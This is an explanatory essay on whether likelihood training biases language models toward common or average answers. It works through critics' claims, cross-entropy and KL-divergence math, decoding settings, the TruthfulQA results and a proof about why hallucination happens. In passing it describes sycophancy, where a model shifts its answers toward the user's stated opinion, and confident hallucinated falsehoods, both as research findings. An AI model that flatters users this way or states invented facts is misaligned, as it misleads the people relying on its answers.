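# Does training language models on likelihood bias them toward consensus and average human behaviour?

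## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to everything that might come next. Developers build one through likelihood training, which means adjusting the model to give the highest probability it can to an enormous body of writing, most of it by people. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start out this way, then get further training to answer questions and follow instructions.

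Critics argue that likelihood training itself limits language models. In its strong form, their claim is that a model trained to predict human text gives the usual answer, so it cannot be more correct, more coherent or more original than the typical writer. It is unclear from this claim what "usual" means, or at what stage of building or using a model the bias toward the usual answer would arise.

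### The case that critics make

Chayka (2025) gives a popular version of the claim in *A.I. Is Homogenizing Our Thoughts*, calling AI a technology of averages. Chiang (2024) writes in The New Yorker's *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* that a short prompt leaves many choices open. A program can make them by averaging what other writers chose, which Chiang thinks produces the least interesting choices available.

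The fullest academic statement of the claim is *Theory Is All You Need*, by the management scholars Felin and Holweg (2024). They imagine a language model trained in 1633 on every text published up to then and asked about Galileo's view that the Earth moves round the Sun. Aristotle, Ptolemy and centuries of textbooks put the Earth at the centre, while Copernicus makes up a tiny part of the corpus. The model has no telescope and cannot run experiments. They conclude that its output would describe Galileo as deluded, and would sooner endorse the astronomer Tycho Brahe's astrology, which was popular. On their account, a model's true statements are a by-product of people having written the truth more often than the falsehood.

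This thought experiment assumes that the view supported by the most text becomes the answer, which is the step that most needs evidence. Something close to a real test is now possible with Talkie, a model described in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Talkie has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930. One could ask it about continental drift, which most geologists then rejected. Telling a current model to pretend that it is 1930 is a poor substitute, because its answers still draw on later knowledge.

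*Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) gives a more recent version of the claim and explains the mechanism in more detail. McBride argues that models learn frequent patterns faster and more firmly than rare ones, and that the usual ways of choosing an output then exclude most of what is rare. In March 2026 he concluded from this that such models could not make scientific breakthroughs. That conclusion has not held up, because AI systems settled long-open problems in mathematics later that year. But those systems had also received a great deal of training beyond imitating text, so the effect of imitation alone is a separate question.

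Even there, "cannot" is too strong. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model only on transcripts of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in its data. They had started from the critics' expectation that this would not happen. Explaining how and when a model can outperform the humans it imitates requires following an answer through the whole process.

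### From the corpus to the displayed answer

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" as an example.

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text a model learns from is its training corpus. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose every training stage is public. Their main corpus supplied up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

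At each position in the corpus, the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The penalty at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training lowers the average penalty through small adjustments to the model, repeated over the whole corpus. If a page contains the words "*The Origin of Species* was written by Charles Darwin", the penalty there is lower the more probability the model put on "Charles" and then on "Darwin". If another page credits Alfred Russel Wallace, the penalty there is lower the more probability the model put on "Alfred". As *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) points out, the "correct" word in this kind of training is the one that occurred in the text.

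The model learns a conditional probability distribution, which is a set of probabilities for the next token that add up to 1. It is "conditional" because the probabilities depend on the text so far. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

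At this point the model is a base model, which means it continues text. If the question about Darwin's book is formatted like a quiz or FAQ, the model is likely to give "Charles" a high probability, because answers tend to follow questions in such documents. The program adds "Charles" to the text and computes a new distribution, in which "Darwin" has the highest probability.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant, and for Olmo 3 it had three parts. Supervised fine-tuning continues likelihood training on a smaller set of chosen example answers. Preference tuning shows the model pairs of answers, one marked as better, and moves it toward the better one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model produce its own answers and reinforces those that pass an automatic check, such as a software test. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via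 Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training at 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3, under one percent of the main corpus. Post-training may still have a large effect, because it changes the same parameters that hold what the model learned before.

The two phases are also not cleanly separated. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into a 100-billion-token stage before post-training. Their base model is therefore not a pure imitation of ordinary human writing, which matters for any experiment that treats a base model as one.

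Finally, a user asks the question. The product usually puts the developer's standing instructions before the question, the model computes its distribution, and a separate rule picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature covers the range between the two. At temperature 1 the probabilities stay as the model computed them, and lower values shift probability toward the tokens that are already most probable. In the toy example, "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at temperature 0.5, and to 0.95 at temperature 0.1. The user sees one sequence of picks. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, insists on distinguishing the learned distribution from any such sample, and uses that distinction to answer the slogan that models are "the average of the internet".

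With Darwin none of this makes much difference, since almost everyone who has written on the matter agrees. It matters when writers disagree.

### A question with three answers

Suppose the corpus contains the same question many times, always in much the same wording and setting. The text that follows gives answer A 60% of the time, answer B 30%, and the correct answer, C, 10%.

A model that learned these shares exactly would assign probability 0.6 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.1 to C. If it is asked a hundred times at temperature 1, about ten of its answers will be right, as many as in a random sample of a hundred of the original texts. Under greedy decoding, the same model with the same learned probabilities answers A every time and is never right.

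McBride illustrates bias toward the majority with a similar example, in which *Hamlet* is credited to Shakespeare in 90% of the training data and to Marlowe in 10%, and a model under default settings almost always outputs "Shakespeare". Dropping the minority view hurts in the case of A, B and C, but in McBride's example the majority is right, so dropping it makes the model more accurate than a randomly chosen text.

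Which of the two is closer to real life depends on how people's errors are distributed. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested this with invented facts and simulated experts. Each expert got a fixed share of the facts right and made independent random errors on the rest. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small model, on the experts' output. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. Greedy decoding did better because a fifth of the experts give the right answer to each question, while the wrong answers are spread over so many alternatives that no single error is as common.

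The A, B, C example deliberately removes that advantage by having six writers in ten make the same mistake. Abreu and colleagues accept that non-experts often share misconceptions, but they describe a second possible advantage, which is that people may write more about what they know well. If specialists produce most of the text on a topic, correct answers will make up a larger share of the corpus than of the population's beliefs. The 60, 30 and 10 in the example are therefore shares of text, and a poll on the same question could give quite different figures.

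### Three things "average" can mean

The mean is a sum divided by a count, so it is defined for numerical answers but not for the names of towns. If A, B and C are the quantities 10, 20 and 60, the mean of the answers in the corpus is 18, which nobody gave. Learning probabilities for whole answers does not in itself push a model towards 18.

The mode is the most common answer, here A. McBride's Shakespeare example illustrates the mode, since nothing lies halfway between Shakespeare and Marlowe, although he describes it as averaging toward a statistical centre. He grants that "mean" is a loose metaphor. It is also misleading, because it suggests blending, while the process he describes is selection.

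Consensus, meaning what most people agree on, can also differ from the mode. If the shares of writers choosing A, B and C were 40%, 35% and 25%, A would still be the mode although most writers reject it. People also leave common knowledge out of their writing. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, cite a finding that language models lean toward describing bananas as green, although nearly everyone would agree that they are yellow. This is presumably because writers seldom bother to say that a banana is yellow, which makes green the more common description in text.

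Giving the mode is sometimes the right behaviour. Wagner and Abend use a biased coin to show that a good model of probabilities and a good guesser should behave differently. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, someone who wants to guess right as often as possible should guess heads on every toss, and will be right 60% of the time. Someone who guesses heads at random on 60% of tosses will be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A user who wants one best answer therefore needs a different setting from a user who wants the spread of possible outcomes.

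### Plausible, correct, consistent

Plausibility is how likely people are to write an answer in a given context. Correctness is whether the answer is true or solves the task, however common it is. Consistency is whether a model's answers to related questions fit together, true or not. An answer can have any one of these properties without the other two.

- **Plausible only.** A model answers that ostriches bury their heads in the sand when frightened. People write this often and it is false. Asked next how ostriches react to danger, the same model replies that they run away.
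- **Correct only.** The imaginary model of 1633 answers, on one draw in a hundred, that the Earth goes round the Sun. Hardly any text of the time supports it. Asked why the Sun rises, the model replies that the Sun travels round the Earth.
- **Consistent only.** A model answers that Charles Dickens wrote *The Origin of Species*. It lists the book among Dickens's works, puts Dickens aboard the *Beagle*, and denies that Darwin wrote any such thing.

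Likelihood training rewards plausibility directly. It can also encourage truth and consistency, to the extent that people mostly write true things that fit together. Consistency cannot be judged from a single answer. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of sycophancy, the habit of shifting an answer toward whatever opinion the user has voiced. Each reply may look sensible by itself, and the fault appears only when someone compares two conversations. They note that the usual training objectives score each answer separately, and they propose making consistency across answers a training goal in its own right.

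### Four claims in place of one

The strong claim now breaks up into four, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Models repeat common falsehoods. To test this one needs questions on which the usual answer is wrong, and a record of what is true.
2. Models' answers vary less than people's. Here the comparison is between many answers from a model and many answers from different people, and truth need not enter into it. Whether people who write *with* a model come to sound alike is a neighbouring question.
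3. Models behave like an average person. This calls for data on how people actually answer or act, and for a decision about which average is meant. If half of a survey's respondents choose 1 on a five-point scale and half choose 5, the mean is 3, and a model that answers 3 resembles none of them.
4. Models contradict themselves across contexts. The comparison is between a model and itself, under a new wording, a different user or a related question.

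Evidence for one of these can be irrelevant to another, or even count against it. Three imaginary models, each given the question with answers A, B and C, illustrate the differences.

| Model | Correct answers | Variety, compared with the corpus | Two answers to the same question disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 0% | Lower | Never |
| Answers A, B and C in the corpus shares | 10% | The same | 54% of the time |
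| Always answers C | 100% | Lower | Never |

The first and third models' answers vary equally little, though one of these models is always right. The second model's answers vary as much as the views of the people who wrote the corpus, so they contradict each other more often than not. A critic who wants a single model to be as varied as a population and as consistent as a careful individual, who holds one opinion on each question, has to say which questions call for variety and which call for consistency.

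## What likelihood training rewards

In the earlier example, 60% of the texts in a corpus answer a question with A, 30% with B and 10% with C, the correct answer. Likelihood training pushes the model, however close it gets, toward the three probabilities a developer would set by hand to get the lowest average penalty.

The penalty for a whole answer is again the negative logarithm of its probability, here measured in nats. When an answer has several tokens, its probability is the product of the token probabilities, so its penalty is the sum of the token penalties.

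If the developer sets the probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, matching the corpus, the loss is 0.51 nats on a text with answer A, 1.20 on one with B and 2.30 on one with C. The average over the corpus is about 0.90. If the developer puts 98% on A and 1% on each of the others, the loss on texts with A falls to 0.02, but the loss on the other four in ten rises to 4.605, and the average rises to about 1.85. With 98% on C and 1% on each of the others, the loss is 4.605 on nine texts in ten, and the average is about 4.15.

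Likelihood training penalises a model for being less varied than its corpus, and far more for being confident in a truth that few writers state. The critics' claim conflates these two effects. They are right that likelihood training penalises unpopular truth, but wrong if they mean that it rewards giving the most popular answer every time.

### Why the best model copies the whole distribution

The same result holds for any set of answers, and the proof is short. Write p(y) for the share of texts that give answer y, and q(y) for the model's probability of y. The average penalty is

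average penalty = −Σ p(y) ln q(y)

where Σ means a sum over all the answers. Since ln q(y) equals ln p(y) minus ln [p(y)/q(y)], the sum splits in two:

average penalty = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)]

The first part is the entropy of the data, a measure of how varied the texts are. It does not contain q, so training cannot change it. In the example it is 0.90 nats. The second part is the KL divergence from the data to the model, written KL(data, model).

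KL(data, model) is never negative, and it is zero only if the model gives every answer exactly its share of the corpus. For every positive number t, ln t is at most t − 1, with equality only when t is 1. Substituting q(y)/p(y) for t, multiplying by p(y) and summing over the answers gives −KL(data, model) on the left and the sum of the q's minus the sum of the p's on the right. The right side is at most 1 − 1 = 0, so KL(data, model) is at least 0. It equals 0 only if q(y)/p(y) is 1 for every answer.

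Of the 1.85 penalty for favouring A, 0.90 is unavoidable for any model and 0.96 is avoidable error (figures are rounded). The model that favours C has an avoidable error of 3.25.

A model scores best by copying the corpus shares because likelihood training uses the logarithm of the probability. Shao, Ma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Beyond MLE* that each further increase in one answer's probability adds less to the score than the last, so at some point the model gains more by raising the probability of the others. If developers instead scored a model by the plain probability it gave to each text's answer, copying the corpus shares would score 0.46 on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1), and putting all the probability on A would score 0.60. Shao and colleagues prove that the best model puts all its probability on the most common answer whenever the score is an increasing convex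 function of the probability, meaning one whose slope never decreases as the probability rises.

The researchers wanted the model to favour the most common outputs, because someone who needs a translation usually wants one good sentence rather than the full range that translators might write. A purely convex score trained poorly because its corrections shrink with the probability of the whole sentence, which is close to zero in a new model. They therefore combined a convex function with the logarithm, and the combination favours common outputs less strongly than a purely convex score. For translation models that produce all their words at once, this raised scores on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, by at least nine points in the best case. The researchers had to change the training objective to make the model favour the mode, the single most probable output, which is good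 evidence that ordinary likelihood training does not push models toward it.

Another of their theorems is less favourable to likelihood training. No matter which increasing, differentiable function of the probability developers choose, the best model never ranks a rarer answer above a more common one. Changing the function can make the model narrower or broader, but it cannot make the model rank C above A. To do that, the training has to use something besides how often each answer appears in the text.

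### Why leaving an answer out costs so much

KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments. KL(data, model), often called forward KL, averages over what people wrote. KL(model, data), or reverse KL, averages over what the model outputs:

KL(model, data) = Σ q(y) ln [q(y)/p(y)]

The difference shows up in models that fail in opposite ways. One model leaves out some answers that people give. Another gives half its probability to nonsense that nobody wrote and divides the other half among A, B and C in the right proportions.

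| Model | KL(data, model) | KL(model, data) |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | Infinite | 0.51 |
| 98% A, 1% B, 1% C | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| Half nonsense, half in the corpus shares | 0.69 | Infinite |

Likelihood training minimises KL(data, model). Sooner or later the corpus will contain an answer to which the model gave zero probability, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, that one text makes the average loss infinite. The penalty for nonsense is much smaller. Nonsense takes probability from real answers, but halving the probability of every real answer adds only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the loss. By this measure, a model that outputs nonsense half the time but otherwise matches the corpus beats one that answers A 98% of the time.

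Reversing the order weights each answer by how often the model gives it. An answer the model never gives adds nothing to the sum, so dropping B and C carries only a small penalty, while giving an answer that nobody wrote carries a very large one. Preference tuning normally includes this reversed penalty, which affects how assistants differ from base models.

Likelihood training alone pushes a model that cannot fit its corpus exactly more towards spreading its probability too widely than towards dropping minority answers. The critics expect the opposite. Real models may still behave differently, because their training data are finite and the fit is never perfect.

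### The same question in a specialist textbook

So far the question has appeared in only one setting. Suppose it also appears in specialist textbooks, where 90% give C and 5% each give A and B. A model that can tell a textbook from other writing can use different probabilities there, and the penalties change substantially.

| Model's probabilities for A, B and C | Average penalty in general text | Average penalty in textbooks |
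|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.90 | 2.16 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 1.85 | 4.38 |
| 1%, 1%, 98% | 4.15 | 0.48 |
| 5%, 5%, 90% | 2.71 | 0.39 |

Near-certainty about C, the worst choice in general text, is close to the best in textbooks. The best model overall uses 60/30/10 for general text and 5/5/90 for textbooks, and the objective doesn't require it to merge them into one distribution. "The usual answer" therefore means the usual answer in documents that begin like the one the model is completing.

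This weakens Felin and Holweg's thought experiment about the model of 1633. They infer its answer from the share of all texts that put the Earth at the centre. A well-fitted model given the opening pages of Copernicus's treatise would continue them by describing the Earth going round the Sun, however rare that view was in the corpus. Their conclusion is more plausible for a neutral question that an ordinary educated person of the time might have asked and answered.

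But learning the difference can reduce the loss very little. Suppose one in a thousand appearances of the question is in a textbook. A model that ignores the setting and answers 60/30/10 everywhere has an extra loss of 1.76 nats on each textbook appearance, which adds less than 0.002 nats to its average loss over all appearances. Training still pushes the model to correct this, but a model with limited size and data has many other errors to correct, most of them more common. Until it corrects this one, it gives the general public's answer in textbooks too. An imperfect fit can therefore bias a model toward the common view, even though the objective itself has no such bias.

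### What the probabilities refer to

When a model gives A a probability of 0.6, the number is an estimate about text, not the chance that A is true. Wagner and Abend treat estimating the distribution of text (source distribution estimation) and estimating the distribution of events in the world (target distribution estimation) as separate tasks. Likelihood training performs the first. The two would give the same result only if the corpus consisted entirely of faithful reports, with each kind of event reported as often as it happens.

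How often people write about an outcome can differ from how likely it is. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean toward "heads" for a coin toss, even when the prompt describes the coin as fair, because people write "heads" more often. Someone who wants the actual probability can still ask the model to state it in words, as in "the chance of heads is 50%". Wagner and Abend caution that the quality of such an estimate depends heavily on the model, which has to infer something other than the frequencies in its training text.

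They also describe how likelihood training can produce a model that always gives the mode. Take their biased coin again, and suppose that everyone knows the bias and the corpus consists of people's guesses about the next toss. Every sensible guesser writes "heads", so a model that copies the corpus perfectly will write "heads" 100% of the time. The narrowing happened before training, when people turned their uncertainty into a single answer. Much question-and-answer text is like this, and so are the example answers that developers use in supervised fine-tuning. A model that always gives the same reply may therefore be accurately copying people who would all have given that reply, so a test of variety needs a comparison with people who answered the same question in the same form.

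Lin uses his distinction between the learned distribution and particular samples to explain why assistants often sound bland. He grants that likelihood training fits the common patterns in text, but notes that the distribution also includes rare ones. He attributes the blandness to product choices: a low temperature, the same standing instructions for everyone, and post-training that favours generic phrasing. He proposes varying the prompt and the sampling settings to test whether the blandness persists.

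The A, B, C example partly supports him. A user who draws twenty answers at temperature 1 from the 60/30/10 model has an 88% chance of seeing C at least once. With the model that puts 98% on A, the chance is 18%. One of Lin's cases works the same way. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 pictures with the image model DALL·E and chose about twenty for an exhibition. Someone who selects from that many outputs can make good use of ones that the model rarely produces.

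But the user has to recognise that C is correct, and someone who could do that reliably might not have needed to ask. Most of Lin's other examples also add something to the model, such as a search program with an automatic scorer or a system that retrieves documents. They show that a product built on a language model can go beyond the typical human answer, but they are weaker evidence about the learned distribution itself. In that distribution, the correct answer to this question has a probability of 0.1, however the product presents it.

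### Can a predictor know more than the people it predicts?

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's main point in a short essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), is that predicting a text can be much harder than producing it. He was arguing against the idea that imitating people takes no ability that people lack, which underlies the claim that models *cannot* do better than typical writers.

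One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply. A model that reads from left to right gets the product first, so it has to factor the product to predict what comes next, which no person could do by hand for large numbers. Another example is the results section of a scientific paper. The scientists ran the experiment and recorded the result, but the model has to assign that result a high probability without running the experiment.

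Once the product appears in the text, it determines the two primes apart from their order, so the entropy of the next few tokens is close to zero. By the derivation above, almost all of a weak model's penalty on those tokens is therefore KL(data, model), the part that a better model could avoid. Training thus continues to reward improvement beyond the level of the people who wrote the corpus.

Readers of the essay correctly objected that rewarding an ability does not produce it. A lottery would also reward anyone who could predict the numbers. What a real model learns depends on its size, design and data, and the lowest possible penalty gives little information about that. The narrower claim, that nothing in the objective caps a model at human ability, still holds. One reviewer added that the question had become academic by 2024, because developers by then used much more than prediction of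 human text. That is a fair point about finished assistants, but it does not apply to the contribution of likelihood training alone.

Suppose the predictor argument is right and a model has worked out that C is correct. In general text, six writers in ten will still write A, so the model still gets its lowest penalty by giving A a probability of 0.6. Its knowledge helps it only where the text depends on the truth, as in a textbook or a report of a measurement. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who can guess which mistakes you will make and performs them when she plays you, though she need not be as error-prone as you are. The predictor argument therefore answers the critics on what a model could know, but much of their criticism still applies to what it outputs by default. A better predictor copies human errors more exactly, which is one way that models come to repeat common falsehoods.

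In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed getting at the hidden ability by asking a good enough model what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do. He thought there was a good chance that the model could extrapolate even if no such person existed. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever replied that it would come from the data of ordinary people, because predicting them well means understanding the thoughts, feelings and ideas behind what they write.

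Sutskever's proposal amounts to changing the context, as the textbook did. Unlike textbooks, though, answers by people far wiser than anyone who has lived don't appear in the corpus. The average penalty weights each context by how often it occurs, so a model with the lowest possible penalty could output anything in a context that never occurs. It might extrapolate as Sutskever hoped, or it might continue as novelists do when they write dialogue for a genius, sounding clever without being right. The objective doesn't determine which will happen, and Sutskever himself claimed only that extrapolation should work "to a pretty decent degree".

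There is evidence that better prediction and greater ability go together. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of the ability in modern AI comes from training a better predictor. He also published OpenAI's record of the average penalty, which he calls log-perplexity, measured on the company's own code held out from training. A summary by overfeed.news (2026), *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. According to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the figure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year.

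However, a model's capabilities depend on more than how well it predicts text. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) compared reasoning models whose parameters are public. Among models whose base versions predicted text equally well, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52% as fast over time as the scores of the best open models (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this carries over to the leading companies' unpublished models. If it does, two models can be equally good at predicting text and differ a great deal in what they do when given a problem.

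In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues that treating "next-token predictor" as a full account of an AI confuses levels of description. At the level where an AI predicts the next token, he says, a human predicts the next sensation, and nobody thinks that fully explains human thought.

### When the data run short

The best possible model has exactly as much variety as its corpus. Real models learn from limited samples, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) shows how this affects their variety.

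They measure variety by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. This is 0.46 for the corpus in the example and 0.96 for a model that puts 98% on A. The collision ratio, R, is the model's figure divided by the corpus's, here about 2.1. An R of 1 means the model is as varied as its data, a higher value means too little variety, and a lower one means too much. At an R of 2, the model has half as many effective choices as the corpus. R does not depend on which answers are common. A model that puts 98% on C also has an R of 2.1, and one that gives A 10% and C 60% has an R of exactly 1.

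Skobelev and colleagues imagine training many models, each on its own sample, and split the average gap between the models' collision probability and the data's into three terms.

Variance between models always reduces the average variety within each model. Suppose a hundred models are each trained on a single text and repeat its answer. About sixty always output A, thirty B and ten C. The shares are right when averaged over all hundred, but each model has no variety, so its collision probability (the chance that two of its answers match) is 1. If each model is instead trained on ten texts and reproduces the shares in its own sample, the expected collision probability is 0.51, much closer to the 0.46 for the true shares.

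Bias is the difference between the average of the models and the data. Its squared size also adds to the collision probability. The third term can raise or lower it, depending on whether the bias favours or works against answers that are common in the data. A model that has learned almost nothing, and still gives A, B and C a third each, gives A too little probability. Its collision probability is 0.33 and its R is about 0.72, so its answers are too varied.

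To measure the three terms, Skobelev and colleagues needed data whose true probabilities they knew, so they invented two languages. For each language, they trained 100 small GPT models at each of 100 sample sizes. In the first language, which had 1,024 tokens, each token depended on the previous sixteen, and the models started from random settings. With the smallest sample, 32,000 sequences, the models were too varied because they were still too close to the even probabilities they started with. With most of the larger samples, which went up to a million sequences, variance and squared bias outweighed this effect and the models were not varied enough.

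For the second language, they first trained the models to favour 32 common tokens, as a rough stand-in for a language model that has already learned from similar text. With only 500 sequences of new data, the models' collision probability was about four and a half times that of the language. This excess came mainly from differences between one model and the next rather than from the initial preference for common tokens, since the third term was negative at that sample size. The third term added to the excess only between about 2,300 and 21,500 sequences, and never made up more than 31% of it.

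Skobelev and colleagues conclude that limited data have no built-in tendency to raise or lower variety. That is true of the formula, but two of its three terms can only reduce variety, and in the first language too little variety was the more common outcome. McBride's worry about rare patterns therefore has some support when data are scarce. The two experiments differ in language, model size and starting point, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of any one of these.

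More data should remove the problem, and Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of KL(data, model), the quantity that likelihood training reduces. If KL(data, model) is 0.01, for instance, the gap is at most 0.1. This bound applies to the text the model learns from, so if a developer fine-tunes on answers by a few similar writers, the model's variety will approach theirs, however varied the wider population is.

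This limit is also a weak guarantee for long answers. KL(data, model) adds up over the tokens of an answer, and two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the limit rules something out only when the total is below one nat. For a 500-token answer, the avoidable error would have to average less than 0.002 nats per token. Above that, a model could come very close to the lowest possible penalty on each token and still write essays that are much more alike than the ones it learned from.

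## Why models repeat common falsehoods, and when they prefer the truth

People often write, wrongly, that ostriches bury their heads in the sand. Likelihood training rewards a model for repeating this claim as often as people write it, whether or not it is true, so a model that fits the text more closely also matches more closely how often people make the mistake.

This does little harm on most questions because the common answer is right, so seeing the effect requires questions where the common answer is wrong.

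### A test built from popular mistakes

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception, in 38 categories that include health, law and conspiracy theories. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is highly probable given the text the model learned from, so that training rewards it. Their contrasting example is GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123, which training didn't reward. GPT-3 gave it because it had not learned multiplication well enough. Better training should therefore make errors like this rarer and imitative falsehoods more common.

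That is roughly what they found. The largest GPT-3 model, given a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, did best and was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family. The largest GPT-Neo/J model, for example, was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a mid-sized GPT-3 model answered that it would shatter into a million pieces, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

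Some of this trend could come from the design of the test. "No comment" counts as truthful, and small models gave more uninformative answers. Even the best GPT-3 model gave answers that were both true and informative only 21% of the time. The researchers also tested many of the questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped the ones it consistently got right, which was bound to lower its score.

But the trend also appeared in a multiple-choice version, where a model can't decline to answer, and in the GPT-Neo/J models, which were not used in the selection. Larger models did better on questions with the same syntax that did not test misconceptions, so the wording does not explain the trend. Imitation is the most likely explanation for much of the result.

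The comparison with people is much weaker. The 94% comes from one participant who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. Lin and colleagues did not measure how many people hold each misconception, and a random sample of the public without a search engine might have scored far lower. The test supports the claim that models repeat common falsehoods, but it does not show that they do so more than the typical person.

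Lin and colleagues expected that training on something other than imitation would help more than making models larger, and they seem to have been right. They later added results for newer models, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned on human preferences, and WebGPT, which could search the web. These models did better, but still scored well below the human participant. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists common misconceptions and conspiracy theories among the errors that post-training reduces. The 2021 scores are therefore evidence about the effects of imitation, but a poor guide to whether a current assistant will repeat a common falsehood.

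### Definitions, harmless patterns and prejudice

The linguist Philip Resnik thinks the problem is more fundamental than a list of misconceptions. In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2025), he gives three statements about nurses: a nurse is a kind of healthcare worker, is likely to wear blue at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion.

All three are statistically true. The first is true by definition. The second happens to be true, and using it does no harm. The third also happens to be true, but someone at a party who assumes that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit is acting on a prejudice. In likelihood training, all three are facts about which words appear together. Resnik concludes that a model has no basis for telling them apart, so it learns the harmful patterns along with the useful ones.

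He writes more about harmful bias than falsehood, but he includes "treatment of misinformation on par with facts" among the things that models absorb from people. By the same reasoning, if only frequency counts, training would treat a popular myth the same way as a well-known fact.

One reader asked Resnik how he knows that models don't work out these distinctions from the text. He admits that he has no proof, but says that anyone who thinks models do work them out owes a counterargument or evidence. He does not accept a model's own answers as evidence, because a model can describe a distinction correctly and still be prejudiced. He cites Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who studied models that had been through extra training against bias. When asked directly, the models gave flattering descriptions of African Americans, but they remained prejudiced against African American dialect. Other readers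 objected that people are biased too. Resnik replies that people have long experience of countering human bias, and that a model's design, unlike human nature, can be changed.

Resnik is right that the training objective does not reward these distinctions for their own sake. But a model may still be able to learn them, because they leave traces in text. People write "male nurse", and they argue about whether the stereotype is fair. Hardly anyone writes about a nurse who has nothing to do with health care. Predicting all this takes more than counting how often "nurse" appears near "she". Resnik also stresses that models learn long chains of indirect connections between words, which makes it harder to be sure that they can't learn these distinctions.

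Models learn more than which words tend to appear together. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) tested models on pairs of sentences built from the same words, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Three base models, each with 7 billion parameters, gave the sensible sentence a higher probability in 93% to 97% of pairs. When the odd sentence was unlikely rather than impossible, as with a boy who tutors his nanny, they did so in 71% to 82% of pairs.

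That is good evidence that the probabilities reflect who does what to whom, but not evidence about truth. The sentences don't include popular myths, and likelihood training rewards plausibility, which stereotypes such as a nurse in a dress also have.

### Errors that nobody wrote

Imitation also produces falsehoods that appear nowhere in the corpus. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Such confident, plausible falsehoods are called hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model should be expected to produce them even if all its training text were true.

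The proof compares writing with marking. Divide all plausible statements into valid ones and errors, and assume that the corpus contains only valid ones. Now set a quiz. Half of its items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in text, and the other half are errors picked at random. Use the model itself to mark each item. If it gives the statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, count that as "valid", and otherwise as "error". With V for the number of valid statements, the result is

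rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × rate of marking mistakes − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and those statements' total share of real text.

A marking mistake can happen in two ways. In the first, the model gives an error a probability above the threshold of 1/E. That error makes up only 1/(2E) of the quiz, so it adds at least twice as much to the rate of generated errors as to the rate of marking mistakes.

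In the second case, a valid statement falls below the threshold. Suppose such statements make up 20% of real text, and so 10% of the quiz. If δ is small, the model also puts about 20% of its probability below the threshold. Valid statements can account for very little of that, because each gets at most 1/E and there are far fewer of them than errors. Nearly all of the 20% must therefore go to errors, which is again twice the share of marking mistakes.

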